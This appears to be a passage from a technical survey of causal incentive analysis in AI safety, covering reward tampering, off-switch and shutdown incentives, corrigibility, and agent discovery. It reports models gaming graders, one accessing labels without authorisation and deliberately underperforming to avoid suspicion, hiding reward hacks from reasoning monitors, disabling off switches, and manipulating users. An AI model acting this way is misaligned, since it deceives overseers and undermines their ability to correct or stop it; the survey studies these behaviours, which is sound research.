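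Some algorithms do find reward-maximising policies. Value iteration, for example, computes the expected future reward of every state and spreads high values back to the states that lead to them. Turner accepts this but says an AI system in the real world can't try everything, so the proofs that such algorithms reach an optimal policy don't apply. Turner's argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The agents that blocked the camera used value iteration on a small grid, which is the case Turner accepts. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about trained language models.

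Everitt and colleagues analyze only whether the training objective gives a reason to tamper. They leave open whether the trained model pursues reward or some other goal. This is compatible with Turner's position, but if Turner is right, a safe objective does not guarantee a safe system. A model could be trained on an objective that ignores future changes to its reward function and still learn a goal that it would act to protect.

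Turner's argument also implies a kind of tampering. A robot that cares about rubbish would avoid pressing the reward button, because doing so could change what it cares about. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that such a system would probably want to control the button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. It would then resemble the agent with the worst result in the table, which walks around the user to keep gathering rocks.

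### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models respond to what they think earns reward. They intervened on a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised a test.

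They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training.

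The documents were not a clean intervention in Heckerman and Shachter's sense, because reading about honesty may itself make a model more honest. But both sets of documents mentioned honesty, so the difference between the two copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so most of the effect came from the documents that said honesty would be rewarded.

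This is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, though Turner had left open what happens when a language model that already knows about rewards goes through reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it wants approval as an end or a means. The o3 versions also adapted to the grader without changing it, which Everitt and colleagues would class as gaming a reward function rather than tampering with it.

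A case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos comes closer to input tampering. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The submission misled anyone who relied on the score about both the model's access to the labels and how good a solution it could have given.

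Developers often look for such behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that a second model reading this reasoning could catch reward hacking in programming tasks far better than checking actions and outputs alone. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating is risky, because the written reasoning then becomes an input to the reward in the causal graph, and the model can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes while cheating as before. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) makes the same point about rewards based on an interpretation of a model's internal workings, which give the model an incentive to obscure its thoughts.

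Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the change in the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start.

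## An agent with an off switch

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that ignored future changes to its reward function let the user correct it. Similarly, an agent that learns as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to disable its off switch. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows which learning algorithms produce this behavior and why.

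Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. On the way it passes through a corridor, where a supervisor uses an off switch to stop it with probability 0.5, in which case it earns nothing. Before the corridor, it can press a button that disables the switch, but the detour reduces its reward by 2. Leaving the switch alone earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, and disabling it earns 10 − 2 = 8. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore disables the switch. An agent that learns as if it will perform every action it chooses leaves the switch alone, because it expects 10 for doing so and 8 for disabling it.

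### Chosen actions and performed actions

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent always performs the action its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule that gives the probability of each action being performed, depending on the state and the policy. The rule can describe a supervisor's interruptions, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, or a damaged motor. It can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network and lets it act only if the inspection goes well.

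In the robot's diagram, A1 is whether the robot presses the button, S2 is whether the switch still works, and A2 is whether the robot continues through the corridor.

```
 (rule) ┄┄┄┄┄┄┄→ [policy] ────→ (A1) ──→ (S2)
    │                │                    │ │
    │                ↓                    │ │
    └─────────────→ (A2) ←────────────────┘ │
                     ↓                      │
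                 <reward> ←─────────────────┘
```

The decision is the policy rather than the individual actions, because the robot does not fully control its actions. The information link from the rule to the policy means that training can adapt the policy to the rule, even if the algorithm never observes the rule directly.

The policy has a reason to adapt only if two directed paths lead from the rule to the reward, one through the policy and one around it. Here the path around the policy is rule → A2 → reward. The policy can affect A2 in two ways, which correspond to two kinds of incentive:

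- The path policy → A1 → S2 → A2 goes through the state of the world. It allows an incentive to reach states with less interference, for example by disabling the switch or hiding from the supervisor.
- The path policy → A2 is direct. It allows an incentive to change the policy itself so that the supervisor interferes less, for example by making a network look harmless under inspection.

This is the diagram of the real environment, but a learning algorithm may in effect optimise for a different one, in which the arrow from the rule to A2 is deleted and the robot performs whatever action it chooses. Only the path through the policy is left, so the robot has no reason to respond to the rule. Langlois and Everitt prove that some algorithms learn the best policy for this second diagram, even though they train in the real environment and the supervisor keeps interrupting them.

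### Three update rules

Q-learning and SARSA both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, they move the value of the action just performed towards a target. The target is the reward received plus the value of some next action, and the algorithms differ in which next action they use:

- **Q-learning** uses the next action with the highest value.
- **Virtual SARSA** uses an action drawn from the policy, whether or not the agent gets to perform it.
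- **Empirical SARSA** uses the action that the agent actually performs next.

In the corridor, continuing has a value of 10 and stopping has a value of 0. Interruptions do not lower the value of continuing, because when the supervisor stops the robot, the algorithm records the action as stopping.

The algorithms then use these values to evaluate the earlier choice. Q-learning's target for walking on without pressing the button is 0 + max(10, 0) = 10, and its target for pressing it is −2 + 10 = 8. Virtual SARSA has the same targets once it has stopped exploring, because its policy is then to continue. Empirical SARSA uses the value of continuing, 10, half of the time and the value of stopping, 0, the other half, so its value for walking on is 5.

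| Algorithm | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Leave it |
| Virtual SARSA | 10 | 8 | Leave it |
| Empirical SARSA | 5 | 8 | Disable it |
| Direct reward maximisation | 5 | 8 | Disable it |

Q-learning computes the corridor's value under do(A2 = continue), which removes the arrow from the interruption rule to A2. Changing the probability of interruption therefore doesn't change which route it chooses. For the two methods that disable the switch, the detour is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2.

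Evolution strategies, a form of direct reward maximisation, try out many policies and keep variations that earn more reward. Because they use only the total reward, they can have both kinds of incentive. Empirical SARSA can have only the incentive to change the state. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that it accounts for the supervisor's changes to later actions but ignores any change to the current one.

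The proofs for Q-learning and both versions of SARSA require the agent to perform every action in every state infinitely often. Exploration can't guarantee this, because a supervisor might never allow some of the actions. Empirical SARSA may also have no stable policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the supervisor replaces an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. The action looks best until the policy is certain to choose it, and then another action looks better.

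The result for Q-learning also depends on what the algorithm records. If it recorded an interrupted attempt to continue as "continue", the supervisor would be part of the environment, like a door that sometimes jams. The value of "continue" would then fall to 5, and Q-learning would disable the switch too.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grids designed by Leike and colleagues in 2017. In Off-Switch, an agent walks towards a goal through a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version of this grid and made the random actions tend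 to lead away from the goal, since otherwise drunkenness would have hindered the agent little.

The table shows what each algorithm had learned to do by the end of training, with 15 runs for each algorithm on each grid.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

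No algorithm did what the designers would want in both grids. The algorithms that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored the random actions just as they ignored the interruptions. The result for virtual SARSA on Off-Switch is less certain than the others, because individual runs moved back and forth between strategies and the average chance of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this.

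Leike and colleagues had found the same contrast between Q-learning and SARSA. They suggested it arose because SARSA learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about the best policy. Virtual SARSA also learns about the policy it is following, yet it behaves like Q-learning, so this explanation can't be right.

Designers can get the right behaviour in both grids by recording the two kinds of interference differently. The algorithm should record the action performed for the off switch but the action chosen for the whisky, so that the whisky's random movements count as part of the environment and lower the value of drinking. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should learn to avoid. The solution also works only if the interference depends on the action chosen in the current state, so it can't handle a supervisor who examines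 the whole policy. A third environment had such a supervisor, and there the evolution strategy learned to behave well only when it was being simulated.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the idea of an agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it. The paper proved that Q-learning already has this property and that SARSA has it after a small change. Langlois and Everitt extended the result to other kinds of interference.

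However, an agent that ignores interruptions also has no reason to protect its off switch. If pressing the button gave a reward of 1 instead of −2, a Q-learning agent would value pressing it at 11 and not pressing it at 10, so it would press it. Disabling the switch would then be a side effect, like the changes in opinion that a recommender can cause without an incentive to cause them.

### Responding to a shutdown command

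A supervisor can physically stop a robot without its cooperation. If the supervisor instead sends a shutdown command, the agent observes it and then decides what to do. Designers want the agent to respond to this command, even though they don't want it to adapt to an interruption rule. By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can have a response incentive on the command only if the command carries information about the agent's utility that its other observations don't provide.

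In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a shutdown request often does carry such information, because people tend to send one when they think something is about to go wrong. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10, but after a request there is a 10% chance that it would cause a loss of 200. The expected value of continuing is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so an agent that counts the loss would stop. Thorstad concludes that anyone who expects agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe must also defend the assumption that those agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

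*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that would have no reason to stop. Its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. Despite its uncertainty, it would resist being switched off, because a request to stop drugging people is not evidence that drugs fail to produce the satisfaction it was told to maximise. Thorstad's argument therefore works only if the agent's utility includes the harm that the supervisor is worried about.

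The incentive to respond can also disappear as the agent learns, because a command has no value as information once the agent knows everything the command could reveal about the user's wishes. A response incentive also does not ensure obedience, since an agent that always does the opposite of what it is told still responds to commands.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers. At a minimum, it must let them change it or turn it off, must not try to deceive or manipulate them, should repair safety measures that break or report the failure, and must preserve their control when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues study a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal unless somebody presses the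 button, in which case it should shut down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

They analyse a proposal called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal utility. If somebody does, it gets a utility for shutting down, plus a correction:

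correction = E[normal utility | not pressed] − E[shutdown utility | pressed].

The correction makes the expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The correction does not depend on what the agent does after a press, so the agent still shuts down. For the robot, leaving the switch alone is now worth 10 in either case, compared with 8 for disabling it. Q-learning uses the same values.

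The proposal fails when the agent builds other machines. Suppose making a machine obey the shutdown button lowers the agent's utility by 0.01. A machine that ignored the button would give a shutdown utility of −1,000 instead of 0, but the correction would rise by enough to cancel that loss. The agent therefore compares a utility of 10 for the disobedient machine with 9.99 for the obedient one, and builds the disobedient one.

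Another failure comes from conditioning where an intervention is needed. Suppose the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so

E[normal utility | not pressed] = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm, which has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. If we use do(not pressed) instead, the coin still lands heads half the time, and the expected utility is 5 with or without the arm.

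Causal indifference, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes this replacement. The agent maximises

E[normal utility | do(not pressed)] + E[shutdown utility | do(pressed)].

The agent prepares for both cases but gains nothing by influencing which one occurs. The disobedient machine now scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, while the obedient one scores 9.99, so the agent accepts the small loss. But Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that a causally indifferent agent has no incentive to keep its supervisor properly informed. If the supervisor doesn't learn about a problem, they may not press the button when they should.

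### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define human control in terms of what the agent does and what the person does. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user into staying, or open a new window after the user asks it to stop. The causal influence diagram contains this path:

```
 [D1] ──→ (H) ┄┄→ [D2] ──→ (S) ──→ <U>
```

D1 is the chatbot's earlier behaviour, H is the user's instruction, D2 is the chatbot's response, S is whether it shuts down, and U is the user's utility. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the chatbot and any agents it has created have shut down. D2 and S are separate in the diagram because a chatbot might decide to stop after creating other agents that keep running.

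They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so the system would certainly shut down if the user asked.
- **Vigilance:** the user asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- **Caution:** the expected utility of shutting down is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome. This rules out a system that makes itself too costly to switch off.

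Obedience has to be defined with the do-operator because a chatbot could manipulate its users so well that none of them ever asks it to stop. Observed conversations would then contain no disobedience, even if the chatbot would ignore a request to stop. The intervention do(H = 0) represents a user making that request anyway, so we can work out how the chatbot would respond.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the user's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant user asks for a shutdown and an obedient system complies. The user therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that shutting down is not harmful.

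A system could give the same guarantee without obeying. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the user, whether or not the user asks. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what it was told. The chatbot is shutdown aligned, but the user is not in control. If the user's wishes changed and they just wanted the chatbot to obey, their utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are exactly what is needed to protect the user against such changes, as long as the changes do not make the user less vigilant.

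Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the overall effect were good, a vigilant user would not need to shut it down.

The definition is also hard to apply, because vigilance and caution depend on the user's true utility. If designers could write this utility down, they could train the system to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Obedience does not depend on the user's values, but designers still have to say what counts as shutting down, because abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network, for example, could be dangerous.

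### From tables to language models

The proofs cover versions of Q-learning and SARSA that store a separate value for every action in every state. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to high reward. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a simple bandit problem in which the environment favoured the actions that the policy was least likely to choose. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other algorithms, and they left its analysis to future work.

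In the robot example, REINFORCE would credit each first action with the reward that actually followed, an average of 5 for leaving the switch alone and 8 for disabling it, so it would favour disabling it. If developers judged actions only by episodes without an interruption, leaving the switch alone would average 10. But that approach conditions on the absence of an interruption, as utility indifference does, so an agent could again improve its score by causing interruptions when episodes were going badly.

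A language model usually receives a shutdown request as text, so its response may depend on what it has learned about such requests as well as on any reward it lost through interruptions. In 63,000 tests of seven current models, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of shutdown requests overall, depending on the setting. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%. These rates do not show which causal diagram the models' training optimised, because the tests measured responses to requests and did not vary how interruptions affected reward during training.

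## Finding the agent in a causal graph

In every diagram so far, the modeler decided in advance which node was the agent's decision and which was its utility. This choice changed the result in the Q-learning example, where the same program had an incentive to control its environment in one diagram but not in another. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes using experiments to make this choice. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

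A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose other prices if its customers reacted to them differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Under an older definition, a system is an agent if naming a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock could count as an agent. The older definition also works badly for a system with two possible actions, because the description of its behaviour is already too simple to shorten.

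Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps following its old rule. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar. The finished policy won't adapt to a changed environment, but the training process would have produced a different policy in that environment.

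### Mechanism nodes

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

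A mechanism node is an extra node for the rule that sets a variable. The mechanism node for X is the slipperiness of the ice (p), for U it is the location of the cheese (q), and for D it is the mouse's policy. In the drawing, mechanism nodes are in curly brackets. The other variables are all in round brackets because nobody has yet established which is a decision or a utility.

```
    ┌─────────────────────────────────┐
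    ↓                                 │
 {policy} ←─────── {ice, p}     {cheese, q}
    │                 │               │
    ↓                 ↓               ↓
   (D) ───────────→  (X) ─────────→  (U)
```

If somebody changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this goes left. The arrow from q to the policy represents this adaptation. It runs in the opposite direction to the arrows below it because the mouse chooses its action for its later effects.

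The mouse has to find out about the change, for example by playing many rounds with the cheese in its new place. An intervention on a mechanism node therefore applies to every round. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as carrying the mouse to the left square once it has finished learning, applies to a single round and leaves the policy as it was. (Newcomb's problem turns on a similar choice between intervening on an action and on the policy behind it.)

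### From experiments to a labelled diagram

The procedure has three steps:

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of nodes, hold all the other nodes fixed by intervention, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. This covers ordinary variables and mechanism nodes alike.
2. **Find the terminal arrows.** Suppose the rule for V responds to the rule for W. Make every variable that W directly affects ignore W. If the rule for V still responds, W matters for its own sake. Then make every variable that V directly affects ignore V. If the response now disappears, the rule for V was responding because of what V leads to. An arrow that passes both tests is a terminal arrow.
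3. **Label the variables.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism node, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the arrow from q to the policy is terminal. U affects nothing else, so the first test cuts nothing and the policy still responds to q. The second test sets p to 0.5, which makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then finds the cheese half the time whichever side it chooses, so it has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from p to the policy fails the first test, because the mouse stops responding to the ice if the chance of getting cheese is the same on both sides. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

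Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The first two are that agents respond optimally to every change and that they always break ties in the same way. The third is that the experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule. The fourth is that terminal arrows enter only the mechanism nodes of decisions. The fifth is that the decisions and utilities form separate connected groups, one for each agent.

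The last assumption excludes some realistic cases. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system share one utility, so the procedure wrongly labels them a single agent. The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's utility, and Bob's choice affects Ann's utility. Ann can then influence her own utility only through the effect of her policy on Bob's policy, so the procedure labels her choice a chance variable.

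Mechanism nodes also show why the predicted-clicks remedy can fail when developers train the click model on past users. If people's opinions started to respond differently to posts, the click model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The graph with mechanism nodes shows this as a path from the rule for influenced opinion, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive analysis of the ordinary diagram is reliable only if agents' policies are the only rules that respond to other rules. They list the work on path-specific objectives, reward tampering and modified actions among the affected applications.

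The division into rules and variables is partly a matter of judgment. Kenton and colleagues criticise Langlois and Everitt for drawing the robot's policy as an ordinary decision when it is a mechanism. A reader replies in *discovering agents*, a page on the forum LessWrong, that the recommender's model of its user is also a mechanism, yet Kenton and colleagues leave it among the ordinary variables.

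### One agent or two

Many reinforcement learning systems combine a critic, which estimates the reward each action will bring, with an actor, which picks the action with the highest estimate. In the diagram, A is the action, S the resulting state and R the reward. Q is the critic's list of estimates, and Y is its estimate for the action taken. The actor's utility is Y, and the critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

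```
 [A] ────→ (S) ────→ (R) ────→ <W>
  │                             ↑
  └──────→ <Y> ─────────────────┘
            ↑
 [Q] ───────┘
```

For example, suppose the reward is 1 in a good state and 0 otherwise. Going left leads to the good state with probability 0.2, and going right with probability 0.9. The critic's estimates are then 0.2 and 0.9, and the actor goes right. If we swap the two probabilities but hold the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes right, so there is no arrow from the rule for the state to the actor's policy. The critic's estimates do respond to the swap when they are not held fixed, and the procedure finds two agents with different utilities.

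A modeler might instead treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. The state and the reward then have no instrumental control incentive, because neither lies on a directed path from Q to W. Paul Christiano raised this case as an objection to incentive analysis, since the whole system obviously steers towards states with high reward. Kenton and colleagues answer that the graph is wrong, and that single-agent criteria don't apply to a system with two agents. They also suggest a coarser graph, [A] → (S) → \<R\>, in which a single agent maximises reward and has the incentive, but they give no argument for using this graph.

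*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes the argument using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The summary is faithful if two calculations always agree. In the first, we intervene in the detailed model, work out the result and translate it into the simple model. In the second, we translate the intervention first and work out the result in the simple model.

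For the actor and critic, the translation keeps only the action, the state and the reward. If someone swaps the two probabilities, the critic revises its estimates and the actor goes left, as would a single agent that maximised reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree in this way for every change to the rules for the state and the reward, so the one-agent graph is valid.

The one-agent model is valid only for the interventions that the translation covers, which don't include interventions on the critic. If an engineer overwrote the estimates with 0.9 for left and 0.2 for right, the actor would go left while the one-agent model still predicted right. The proof also uses a critic whose estimates are correct for both actions, although the critic's utility depends only on its estimate for the action taken. Suppose the estimates were 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right. The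 actor would go left, the critic's estimate for left would be correct, and neither would have a reason to change. This can happen in practice when an actor stops exploring too early, and the pair then doesn't behave like one agent maximising reward.

Two agents that share a goal can't always be modeled as one. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. Two separate agents may both keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would merge the two agents because they share a utility, but the merged model would sometimes predict the wrong outcome.

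Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group acts like a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new outcome by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with a forecast that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 95% under a voting scheme whose payments make it best to vote honestly, and by 89% when the median vote decided. It increased the error by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided, because a country whose policy depends on a lottery among its citizens has no stable preferences.

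One worry in AI safety is that several AI systems together could form an agent with a goal that none of them has. Jørgensen and colleagues rule this out in one case. They prove, roughly, that a variable isn't an agent in any interesting sense if none of the parts that make it up would change its rule in response to changes elsewhere. They suggest that similar results could help show that AI systems debating each other aren't colluding. That would need a stronger theorem, because trained debaters do adapt.

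### Must an agent have a causal model?

A system can be an agent by this definition without understanding causes, because its training process may adapt by trial and error whenever the environment changes. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent has to adapt without retraining and does well under a large enough set of distributional shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

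A distributional shift is a change in how some variables are generated, and it is represented as an intervention. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3 to it. They also use mixtures, which apply one of several local interventions at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred and chooses a policy for it. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that shift.

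If the regret is zero for every such mixture, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the ancestors of its utility. If the regret is at most δ, they determine an approximation. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may leave out weak arrows.

The proof relies on querying the agent about different mixtures to find the point at which its decision switches. For example, suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients for an infection and scores 1 for each correct decision. The doctor has no information about individual patients. A drug weakens the immune system, so the infection rate is 0.4 with the drug and 0.1 without it.

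Ask the doctor about an imaginary ward in which a share λ of the patients have been put on the drug and all the others have been infected deliberately. The infected share is

0.4λ + (1 − λ) = 1 − 0.6λ.

The doctor should treat everybody if this is above one half and nobody if it is below, so the decision switches at λ = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Somebody who knows only the switching point can calculate the infection rate, 1 − 0.5/0.83 ≈ 0.4. In a second imaginary ward, where a share λ goes without the drug, the switch comes at 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, which gives a rate of 0.1. An observer who sees only the doctor's decisions to treat or not treat can learn from the two switching points that the drug affects infection, and by how much.

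If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, the switch may come at any infected share between 0.45 and 0.55. The estimates could then lie between 0.33 and 0.45 with the drug and between 0 and 0.18 without it. The drug's effect would still be visible, but an effect of two or three percentage points would not.

The theorem requires that the best policy depends on how the environment works, and that the agent's decision affects its utility but not the rest of the environment. Diagnosis and classification tasks meet this second condition, but Markov decision processes don't. The theorem also excludes some finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable changes only the variance of the utility, not its average. The most demanding requirement is that the agent performs well under interventions on all the environment's variables, including ones it can't observe. Richens and Everitt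 expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph.

The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its policies contain the same information as the model. This doesn't show where a neural network stores that information or whether it uses it in anything like causal reasoning. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good policies under all these shifts. The same model would work for any other goal in that environment, so training for robustness on one task could give a system the knowledge it needs for many others.

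### Agents that act on the world

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, because they had excluded such decisions mainly to simplify the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. In the planning paper, an agent that doesn't know which shift has occurred keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and the shift, and standard planning methods still work.

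Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace shifts with goals. The agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of them observable and reachable, whose transition probabilities don't change. It can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

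√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent receives goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. For example, the agent could bet on whether a door will open at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which it switches its bet shows roughly how likely the door is to open.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for 10 subgoals, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. An agent that can handle long tasks must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01 and 100 subgoals, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a generally competent agent could still know nothing about a rare accident.

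The result counters an old argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even when optimal, provides no useful information about the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

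This kind of world model is also less than a full causal model, because it gives the effects of the agent's own actions on the state as a whole but not how the variables within the state affect one another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent sees the whole state.

### Predicting an agent after a shift

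In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that even if a capable agent has a causal model, its behaviour in a single environment often isn't enough for developers to infer that model and predict what the agent will do in new situations. They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where developers observe it. They also assume that it maximises a known utility, which sets aside goal misgeneralization, where the agent has learned another goal.

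In one example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure (Z) also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have Z = 1. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Developers then want to use the system for people who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. Treatment 1 is the better choice for them, but the system will not necessarily choose it.

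But the other 60% of patients have never had Z = 1, and the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment if they did. Depending on what the system believes about them, it could expect treatment 1 to succeed anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time under do(Z = 1), and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the data equally well. Under do(Z = 1), treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time in the first model, while the rates are 40% and 80% in the second. A system with the second model would choose treatment 0, and we could not tell which model a system had by observing it before the shift, however long we watched.

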